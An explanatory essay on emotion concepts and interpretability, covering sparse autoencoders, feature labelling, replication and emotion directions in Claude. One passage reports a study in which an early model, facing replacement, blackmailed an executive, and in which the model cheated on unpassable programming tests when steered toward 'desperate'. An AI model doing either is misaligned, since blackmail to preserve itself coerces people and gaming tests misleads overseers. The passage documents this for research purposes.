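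Similarity judgements can determine the circle without determining which axes to draw through it. David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes rotated by 45 degrees, often called positive and negative activation. Take a tense state with valence −1 and arousal 1. On the rotated axes, its scores are

positive activation = (−1 + 1) / √2 = 0

negative activation = (1 − (−1)) / √2 ≈ 1.4

One psychologist can describe a state as unpleasant and aroused, while another describes the same position as high in negative activation and neutral in positive activation. Researchers who find a plane of emotion in a model face the same choice of axes, and an axis with no English name may come from rotating two axes that have names.

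The circumplex also leaves a lot out. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and involve high arousal, so it places them close together, although fear usually makes people retreat and anger makes them attack. In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner looked for finer distinctions by showing people 2,185 short videos and collecting reports of how the videos made them feel. Some participants chose from 34 emotion terms, and others rated the videos on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and dominance. Cowen and Keltner concluded that at least 27 kinds of experience were needed to explain the reports, including awkwardness, nostalgia and "empathic pain". They also found gradual transitions between many of these, such as from anxiety to fear. But participants who choose from 34 terms can't reveal a 35th category, so this method is also partly limited by the words it uses.

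Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that emotion words name fixed states. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses learned concepts to make sense of the body's condition in a particular situation, so a pounding heart can become fear before an operation or excitement before a wedding. She cites reviews of brain imaging in which no region responded consistently and specifically to one emotion. If she is right, teaching someone a new emotion concept could change what that person feels as well as how they describe it. The automatic reactions Griffiths describes, such as fear, are a problem for her view if each has its own evolved mechanism.

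### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

If people learn emotion concepts from those around them, the concepts should differ between cultures. Jackson, Watts and colleagues tested this in 2019 with data on 2,474 languages, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*. They used colexification, where one word expresses two concepts. The English word "funny", an example from *From Text to Thought*, means both "humorous" and "odd". Persian "ænduh" covers both grief and regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. Colexification often happens because speakers see two concepts as similar.

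Jackson and colleagues built a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, linking two concepts more strongly when more languages used the same word for both. They divided each network into clusters and compared the clusters between families using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusters and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

A small example shows how the index works. Suppose one family puts anxiety with fear and grief with regret, while another puts anxiety, grief and regret together and leaves fear alone. The four concepts form six pairs. The first family joins two of them and the second joins three, so chance would give 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 pair that both join. They do have exactly one in common, grief and regret. The highest possible value counts as the average of two and three, so the index is

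(1 − 1) / (2.5 − 1) = 0

Across all pairs of real language families, average agreement was 0.09 for emotion concepts and 0.35 for colour concepts. When Jackson and colleagues kept only the pairs that agreed more than expected by chance, the average was still lower for emotions (0.22) than for colours (0.41). Neighbouring families had slightly more similar emotion clusters (the correlation between distance and agreement was −0.26), as one would expect if languages borrow or inherit their emotion concepts.

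The variation had limits. Jackson and colleagues had 200 people rate the concepts on six dimensions, then tested how much worse they could predict the clusters when they left out each dimension in turn. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and activation, their term for arousal, in the other six. Dominance, certainty, sociality and the tendency to approach or avoid mattered far less. Even valence had exceptions, since some Austronesian languages use one word for both pity and love.

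In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary on the study, Asifa Majid raises several problems. Much of what linguists know about small languages comes from word lists, which they often collect through a shared regional language. Neighbouring languages might therefore look similar partly because the same linguists translated them in the same way. The method also treats grief and regret as separate concepts everywhere. Persian speakers may instead have a single broader concept, just as speakers of a language with one word for green and blue may have one concept, "grue". Finally, people whose languages have different emotion words may still feel the same emotions.

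Majid also describes "awumbuk", a feeling English has no word for. Baining people in Papua New Guinea feel it when overnight guests leave, and it makes them listless and unable to do ordinary tasks for about three days. As with "schadenfreude", a short description conveys much of the concept.

### Rebuilding the list of mental functions

Everyday words also shape the categories that psychologists study in experiments, such as "self-control" and "impulsivity", which they measure with tests and questionnaires. Russell Poldrack and others have tried to replace these inherited categories with an ontology, here meaning a formal account of mental functions and how they relate. Poldrack first set up the Cognitive Atlas, a public catalogue that links proposed functions to the tasks used to measure them. Listing a function doesn't show that it is real, so he and his colleagues then tried to derive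 the categories from data.

In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) studied self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. They gave 522 people 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires. In one task, people had to press a key quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared. The questionnaires covered traits such as impulsivity and willingness to take risks. To avoid assuming that self-regulation was a single thing, the researchers also included tests of other abilities and traits. They extracted 193 measurements, 129 from tasks and 64 from questionnaires.

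If the tasks and questionnaires measured the same trait, people who scored well on one should have scored well on the other, but the scores were almost unrelated. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore had to analyse the two separately, and found 12 factors in the questionnaires and five in the tasks. Psychologists had assumed that two things were the same because they had the same name, a mistake Eisenberg and colleagues call a jingle fallacy.

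The questionnaires also predicted outcomes in people's lives, including drinking, smoking, mental health and income, better than the tasks did. For people whose data had not been used to fit the predictions, the questionnaire factors accounted for 10% of the variation on average, and the task factors for 1%. Individual tasks were often unreliable, but 150 people who repeated everything got similar scores on the combined task factors, so random error probably isn't the main reason those factors predicted so little. The questionnaires may have had an unfair advantage, because the outcomes were also self-reported. Someone who drinks heavily may call himself impulsive because he knows that he drinks.

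Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is probably not a single trait, or even a coherent set of traits. Like "weed", the word may group things that have little in common except that they matter to us. One of their new factors, "goal-directedness", combined goal-setting, self-control, grit and thinking about the future. In the tasks, the time people needed to stop an action correlated with the time they needed to perceive a signal and respond. They point out that without measures of both, they would probably have found a separate stopping factor and called it "response inhibition". The agreeableness factor likewise depended on their including a Big Five questionnaire.

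The tasks also produced 15 clusters of related measurements, four of which were too ambiguous for the researchers to name. These four are the nearest thing in this study to psychological categories without words, but each contained only a few measurements, and small changes to the factors moved some measurements between clusters. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore left open whether the four were noise or early signs of real categories. Researchers could test this by designing new tasks that should fall into the same cluster and checking whether they do.

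## Finding concepts without starting from a list of words

Eisenberg and colleagues could find new groupings only among the tests and questionnaires they had chosen. Researchers who study language models face much the same limit when they begin with a list of words. To find a direction for jealousy, they use the same subtraction as in the toy example for anger:

direction = (1/n) Σ a(x) over the n jealous texts − (1/N) Σ a(x) over all N texts

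where a(x) is the activation for text x. This is known as the difference-of-means method.

Someone has to decide which texts are about jealousy, for example, so the method looks only for concepts that people can already name or describe. Anger deflection is a partial exception, because Sofroniew and colleagues were looking for hidden anger and the directions they found turned out to track something else. But such accidental discoveries are limited to concepts close to the words on the list. Feldhus and Kopf similarly criticise methods that test for a fixed set of concepts, because these can miss whatever is new in the model.

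Researchers can instead start from a model's activations, look for recurring patterns, and only then ask what each pattern means. They usually use a sparse autoencoder to find the patterns.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A large body of text covers many thousands of concepts, but each sentence involves only a few. A sparse autoencoder therefore has a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

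Suppose an activation x has D numbers and the dictionary has M features, with M usually much larger than D. One half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table with a row of weights for each feature, b_enc adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The other half, the decoder, turns these activities back into an activation:

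x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity. λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

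Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activities of 3 on (1, 0) and 4.25 on (0, 1) rebuild the activation (3, 4.25) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7.25 = 0.725. Using only the feature (0.6, 0.8), at an activity of 5.2, gives

5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16)

which is off by 0.12 and 0.09. The loss is now

0.12² + 0.09² + 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.0225 + 0.52 = 0.5425

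The single feature has the lower loss despite its small error, so training favours it. Many newer autoencoders use a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activities for each activation, setting the rest to zero. If the encoder in this example used the three directions as its rows of weights, the activities would be 3, 4.25 and 5.2, and with K = 1 only the 5.2 would remain.

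No step in this procedure requires a word for the concept. If texts about a particular mixture of pride and embarrassment often produce activations near (3, 4.25), the dictionary can gain a feature for that mixture whether or not English has a name for it.

An unexpected feature can still represent a concept that already has a name. In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for working with known ones. On 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. Simple prompting also worked better than the features for getting a model to write about a chosen topic. Unlike a classifier, though, an autoencoder can provide a list of candidate concepts without being given a topic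 first. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer the question. For example, a researcher might find that surprise, which already has a common name, predicts which headlines people click on.

### How features get labels

An autoencoder's features have numbers but no names, so researchers label them much as they label neurons, by showing another model the passages that activate each one most. Of the two standard prompts compared in *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), one shows the labelling model the top five passages and the other shows it the top 20.

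OpenAI scored labels for neurons by using them to predict the exact activity on every token. This takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use yes-or-no tests. In detection, a model reads the label and classifies passages by whether they activate the feature. If it is right about 45 of 50 passages that activate the feature and 40 of 50 that don't, the score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers can also have a model write new passages that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature, or steer with the feature and check whether the label fits the output.

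A high detection score doesn't show that an existing word fits a feature, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for missing words. Boggust and colleagues note that labels that are too broad can score as well as ideal ones. The non-activating passages are usually random, so few of them are near misses. Suppose a feature responded only to anger deflection and a model labelled it "anger". The label might score 0.95 against random passages about tax law and football, because they contain little anger. If those passages were replaced with ones of people shouting at each other, a reader who relied on "anger" would accept them as well, and the score could fall towards 0.5.

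A low score also doesn't show that no word fits, because labels vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. When Boggust and colleagues gave the labelling model five different samples of the same feature's passages, one of two standard prompts produced identical labels 12.2% of the time and the other never did. Restricting labels to a small formal language that combines exact strings, forms of a word and topics raised the figure to 33.6% with about the same accuracy. Two differently worded labels can mean the same thing, but judging a feature by a single label still depends partly on chance.

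### Features that seem to have no word

A visitor to Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of autoencoder features, found many GPT-2 features that seemed coherent but matched no word in any language the visitor spoke. This is very weak evidence that the model has concepts beyond human vocabulary, although it is what we would expect to see if it did. People are good at finding a common theme in a dozen passages, especially when they know that a machine grouped them. The visitor did not test the themes on new passages, where they might have failed. The judgment that no word matched also depended on one person's vocabulary.

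Some features may also have no good label because they respond to several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, tested this by giving every feature five labels. They took 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activity, grouped them by meaning into five clusters, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating passages. They applied the method to both neurons and autoencoder features. One neuron that earlier researchers had considered "possibly monosemantic" (responding to one thing) responded to a very mixed set of topics.

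Each label was scored using ten passages that a model wrote to fit it and 1,000 random passages. The score is the share of the 10,000 pairs in which the fitting passage activates the feature more than the random one, so chance is 0.5. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single label. Some of that gain comes from picking the best of five tries, since the average of all five was only 0.65. The advantage disappeared on autoencoder features. For Gemma 2, the best of five scored 0.54 and the existing Neuronpedia label scored 0.62.

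Kopf and colleagues also measure how similar a feature's five labels are, and treat dissimilar labels as a sign that the feature mixes several concepts. Their measure roughly agreed with the ratings of seven people, but it could misclassify features that track a single concept with no word for it. For example, a feature might track the relief people feel when someone turns down an offer they felt obliged to make. Its five clusters might be about moving house, lending money, babysitting, lifts to the airport and Christmas dinner. The labels would have little in common, so the measure would wrongly suggest that the feature mixes several concepts. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cover only what natural language can express.

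### Good labels from random networks

A feature's label can score fairly well even when the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models with random weights, which cannot predict text. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

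In many settings, labels for the randomised models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, particularly in larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared. In a randomised model, the word "jealous" still starts from the same numbers wherever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a labelling model can describe it correctly.

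The features in trained and randomised models did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised ones. A feature that responds to many different wordings of the same state of mind is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact than one that responds to a single word.

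Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed all the dictionary directions at random values. In another, called "soft-frozen", they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from a random start. On Gemma 2, the soft-frozen version nearly matched a fully trained autoencoder, scoring about 0.87 against 0.90 on labels and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

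This result is less bad than the name "soft-frozen" suggests, because 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, causal editing scores dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, label scores and successful edits are clearly not enough to show that a particular feature is one of the model's own concepts.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, so they could check which directions an autoencoder found. Four types of autoencoder each recovered about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common. If an unnamed psychological distinction matters only in an occasional conversation, an autoencoder could easily miss it and still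 reconstruct the activations well.

### Different runs, different features

Autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same activations from a small Pythia model, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired features from one autoencoder with features from the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if both its encoder weights and its dictionary directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries four times as large, 30% were shared.

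With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. Some of these still had good labels, so a feature can make sense to a reader and yet not reappear when someone repeats the training. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

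In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They compared only the dictionary directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Deleting them damaged GPT-2's predictions less than deleting stable features, even when four times as many were deleted. Far fewer features were stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, so testing for replication can reveal a failure that label scores miss.

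Although individual unstable features rarely came back, together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Russell's circle of emotions raised a similar problem, because Watson and Tellegen could draw other axes through the same plane. To test whether this freedom to choose axes could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 directions spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 reliably, but a feature for one of the 20 came back in only about a quarter of the runs. If a psychological feature behaves like this, the evidence may support a claim about the plane but not about the particular direction found in one run.

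Too little training data also makes features harder to reproduce. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

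*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It assumes that each representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed but enormous set. It proves that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole set will still recover the most common atoms, and a larger one will add rarer atoms. The dictionary learns atoms rather than combinations for the same reason that someone with a tiny vocabulary who often sees a tree beside a pavement is better off with separate words for "tree" and "pavement". A single word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one for the pair and one for "without the pavement".

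The theory predicts that features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. They also found that 26–59% of features matched between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text. The study used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so the figures may not apply to the layers of a chatbot.

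These results are less contradictory than they look, because common features seem to replicate fairly well and rare ones poorly. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features were the ones that all their runs shared, and in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the directions that autoencoders recovered were the common ones. People tend to have words for what they often need to talk about, so many of the unnamed concepts may be among the rare features.

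### Splitting and absorption

What counts as one feature also depends on the size of the dictionary. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is known as feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues, for example, found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A feature for fear might similarly split into fear in medical letters and fear in horror stories. English has no single word for either, but the split would reflect the researcher's choice of dictionary size more than it would reflect the model. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries but came back in the largest ones.

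Feature absorption can produce something that looks even more like an unfamiliar concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified this problem, which arises when one concept always comes with a more general one, as road rage always comes with anger. Suppose anger contributes (1, 0) to an activation and whatever is specific to road rage contributes (0, 1), so a text about road rage has the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each part needs a total activity of 2 to rebuild it. If the road rage feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone can rebuild the activation with an activity of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training pushes the anger feature to zero on texts about road rage.

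A researcher would then find a feature for "anger, except behind the wheel". The feature would be consistent and no word would match it, but the sparsity penalty alone would have created it.

In Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responded to most words starting with "s" but not to "short". A simple probe could still detect from the same activations that "short" starts with "s", because a separate feature for the word "short" had absorbed that information. This feature's direction pointed only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with s" as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with s" signal. When they removed the "starts with s" component from the "short" feature's direction, the feature stopped affecting how the model spelled the word. They found absorption in all of the hundreds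 of autoencoders they tested, and changing the autoencoders' size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction, but some concepts probably don't. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. An autoencoder has to represent a circle with several features, and different runs can divide it in different places. One feature might represent Thursday evening to Saturday morning, a part of the week that English has no word for. The same could happen with emotions. Cowen and Keltner found a gradual transition from anxiety to fear, and any part of that transition might become a feature without a name.

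The strong feature hypothesis is the view that everything a network computes breaks down into directions, each with one meaning that people can understand. Many networks have some useful directions of this kind, but that doesn't show that everything they compute breaks down this way. One objection is that a dictionary can give combinations of concepts their own features. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six directions, yet a large enough dictionary could contain nine features, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, it could have a feature for every text in the training data and achieve perfect reconstruction without containing any concepts. So adding more features doesn't necessarily bring the dictionary closer to the concepts the model uses.

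Another objection is that a direction can have a clear role in the network without representing anything about the text. Programs use variables to count how many times they have repeated a step, and a network might use a direction in the same way. The passages that activate it most would seem to have nothing in common, and it would be a mistake to call it a psychological concept without a word. To understand it, a researcher would have to trace how the rest of the network uses it.

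A network may also be able to do something without representing it in any one place. Dennett has argued that knowledge can be tacit, meaning that it exists only in how a whole system behaves. A chess program can always move its knights legally even if no part of it encodes the rule for knights. A language model could likewise treat jealous characters consistently without a direction for jealousy. So a search that finds no feature for a concept is not good evidence that the model lacks the concept. Finding a feature for jealousy also wouldn't explain how the model works out that a person is jealous.

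### From a feature to a claim

The order of the tests matters, because asking people for a word is pointless if the feature is an artefact. A researcher could test the imaginary feature that tracks relief at a declined offer as follows.

1. Replicate it. Train several autoencoders from different random starts, with plenty of data and at more than one dictionary size, and check whether the direction returns. Fix the similarity threshold in advance. If the direction doesn't return, check whether the region around it does.

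2. Test it on new text. People who have not seen the top passages should write scenes that contain this kind of relief, along with near misses in which someone accepts the offer, or declines it and disappoints the person who made it. Train a probe on some of the scenes and run it on the rest. If the probe responds to scenes where the feature stays at zero, absorption is a likely cause.

3. Steer with it. In a scene where a neighbour declines help, adding the direction should make the person who offered sound relieved, and not simply happier. The comparison with equally large pushes in other directions should include the directions for "relief" and "happiness".

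4. Compare it with a random control. Repeat the whole search, including the labelling, on a copy of the language model with random weights and again with a dictionary of frozen random directions. The feature should beat the best feature from these searches and not just the average one.

5. Only then ask whether a word is missing. Here "relief at a declined offer" might well be enough for readers to sort the scenes correctly, near misses included. In that case English has a lexical gap, but five words fill it.

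## Emotion representations in language models

Sofroniew and colleagues began their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of English words, a method poorly suited to finding concepts that English lacks. Most of what they found fits everyday emotion categories. But some of the patterns depend on who is speaking, or on whether an emotion matters to the next few words, which are distinctions that English emotion words don't make.

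### From words to directions

The list has 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. Because every emotion had the same topics, subtracting the overall average should remove most of what is specific to the topics.

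The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through it. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then computed a direction for each emotion using difference of means.

The resulting directions still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To find these, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough components to account for half the variation in the neutral dialogues and projected them out of every emotion direction. For a direction v and a neutral component u of length one, the calculation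 is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

If v is (2, 1, 2) and u is (0, 1, 0), then v · u = 1 and v′ = (2, 0, 2), which no longer responds to whatever u tracks. The main findings also held without this step.

### What matches human categories

Similar emotions had similar directions. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 directions into ten clusters, which grouped joy with excitement, sadness with grief, and anger with hostility. A less obvious cluster contains "proud", "smug", "greedy", "valiant" and "vindictive". Claude named it "Competitive Pride", and a hopeful reader might interpret it as a concept that has no word, something like the feeling of coming out ahead of someone.

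But the boundaries of such clusters are unreliable, because the clustering method starts from random points. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B and ran the clustering from 50 random starts. Comparing the runs with one another gave an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.69, where 1 means identical clusters. The joy, anger and fear clusters appeared consistently, but other clusters split and recombined.

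The first principal component of Claude's emotion directions accounts for 26% of the variation among them, and the second for 15%. To interpret them, the researchers used human ratings of emotion words that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 words. Positions on the first component correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions on the second with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The squared correlations show about 66% and 44% shared variation. The two components therefore roughly reproduce the circumplex that psychologists found in people's judgements.

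Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising. They expect a much simpler language model, or even the emotion words alone, to show a similar structure, and they treat the result as a sanity check.

A method that starts from words can hardly find distinctions that the words don't capture. For example, a model might represent anger at someone else as (1, 1) and anger at oneself as (1, −1). If the "angry" stories contain equal numbers of each, their average is (1, 0). The model distinguishes the two kinds of anger, but the averaged direction doesn't include the difference. Principal component analysis can't recover it, because every component is a combination of the 171 directions. After their mean is subtracted, those directions span at most 170 dimensions, while an activation in Gemma 2 27B has 4,608.

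The wording of the stories also produces much of the structure. Stories about joyful and happy people use similar vocabulary, so almost any summary of the text will put them close together. Hollowell tested this by building emotion directions from the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the first component correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. But the correlation for arousal was only 0.18 at the start and reached 0.67 later, so the model's layers contribute most of it.

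The match with human categories is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has other categories as well. The first two components leave 59% of the variation in Claude's emotion directions unexplained. In Gemma, the third component accounts for 11.6% of the variation, nearly as much as the second. Some of this third component is arousal rather than an unnamed emotional dimension, since the second and third components together predicted arousal ratings better than the second alone (0.75 against 0.67).

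### Evidence that the model uses the directions

Steering with the directions changes what Claude does. In one test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 0.05 times the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" direction to about 70% when they added it.

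Equally large pushes along other emotion directions had different effects, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the results. Unpleasantness in general doesn't explain them either, because pushes toward "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail.

This is good evidence that the model uses the directions, but weaker evidence that the English labels are exact. In one programming task, the "desperate" direction grew more active as attempts failed and less active once a cheat had worked. When the researchers added the direction, Claude cheated more often, but its writing sometimes stayed composed and methodical. The label "under pressure to reach a goal" would fit these cases about as well as "desperate".

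### Emotions that matter to the next words

In folk psychology, an emotion usually belongs to a person and lasts for a while. A man whose wife has just died is still sad while he orders lunch. The emotion directions in Claude instead mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and the words about to follow.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed this with eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a good reply. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous. The researchers measured the emotion directions at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of measurements were barely correlated (r = 0.11). The measurements at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than those from the user's message did (r = 0.59).

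The directions respond to context. In another test, a user described an anniversary party in identical words in two versions of a message, after saying that things in their marriage had been "really hard" lately in one and "really good" in the other. In the later layers, the "happy" direction remained more active in the good version throughout the description of the party. When a text described one person as calm and someone else as feeling another emotion, the "calm" direction became active again at a later "her" that referred to the calm person. The model seems to use attention to retrieve each person's emotion when it becomes relevant, instead of representing it at every token.

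These directions group cases differently from emotion words. If the widower tells the waiter a joke, "sad" still describes him, but the "sad" direction would probably be fairly inactive during the joke. "Tone" is a closer match, since a passage can change tone while its author's feelings stay the same, but the Tylenol message activated the "terrified" direction even though its tone was cheerful. A phrase such as "the emotion that bears on what comes next" seems to convey the concept, so this looks like a lexical gap that a phrase can fill. To confirm this, researchers would have to give readers the phrase and check whether they could predict the activations on new passages.

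### The search for a lasting state

The method might have caused this result. In the stories used to compute the directions, the characters mostly express what they feel, so the averages could have missed a separate representation of emotions that characters feel but aren't showing. To look for one, the researchers wrote introductions that assigned a character one of 15 emotions and followed them with five kinds of text. They then trained a single classifier on all five kinds to identify the assigned emotion from activations on the character's words. The classifier performed as follows on the held-out tenth of the data.

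| What the character does after the introduction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about an unrelated, neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 76% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 83% |

The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data, although these scores are well above the 7% or so expected from guessing. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and the activations were very weak.

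The neutral conversations support this suspicion. They came from an existing set of dialogues, and the model wrote only the introductions. In the other four conditions, the model wrote the character's words after the emotion was assigned, so the wording could have contained clues. Accuracy was much lower in the neutral conversations, where such clues were impossible. It was still nearly six times chance, so some information from the introduction did reach the later tokens.

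A pattern that doesn't recur in new texts fails the first check for a concept, so there is no candidate to compare with English words. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model might still represent lasting emotions in a form that a linear probe can't read, or might retrieve them through attention only when they are needed. If the model has no such representation, that would be the reverse of a lexical gap, since English would have a word for something that the model doesn't represent in any one place.

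### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, the model has to keep track of at least two speakers' emotions. To find out how it separates them, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, in which each character had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed four directions for every emotion by measuring each character's emotion on that character's own turns and on the other's turns.

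The direction for the human's anger during the human's turns was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. The direction for the human's anger during the assistant's turns also resembled the one for the assistant's anger during the human's turns. But the directions for a speaker's own anger and the other party's anger were nearly perpendicular. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the human and the assistant with two people. So Claude seems to have one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, and neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. This finding covers only emotions, and models can still have directions for the assistant's character traits.

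English makes this distinction with pronouns rather than emotion words, since "angry" applies to either party. "My anger" and "your anger" also switch which person they refer to whenever the speaker changes. If the directions tracked only this, two ordinary words could express each of them.

The directions for the other speaker's emotions, however, seem to represent more than those emotions. When the researchers added the direction for the other speaker's fear while Claude replied to a simple greeting, Claude offered reassurance ("You're safe"). Adding the direction for the present speaker's fear made Claude plead for help. Adding the direction for the other speaker's anger made it apologise.

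The similarities between the two sets of directions fit this behaviour. The present-speaker directions closest to the other speaker's anger are "sorry" (with a cosine similarity of 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). The closest to the other speaker's nervousness is "impatient" (0.33), a less kind response. The closest to the other speaker's fear is "valiant" (0.27), though "trapped" and "afraid" are also near. The overlaps are only partial, since a cosine similarity of 0.36 means that "sorry" accounts for about 13% of the squared length of the direction for the other speaker's anger.

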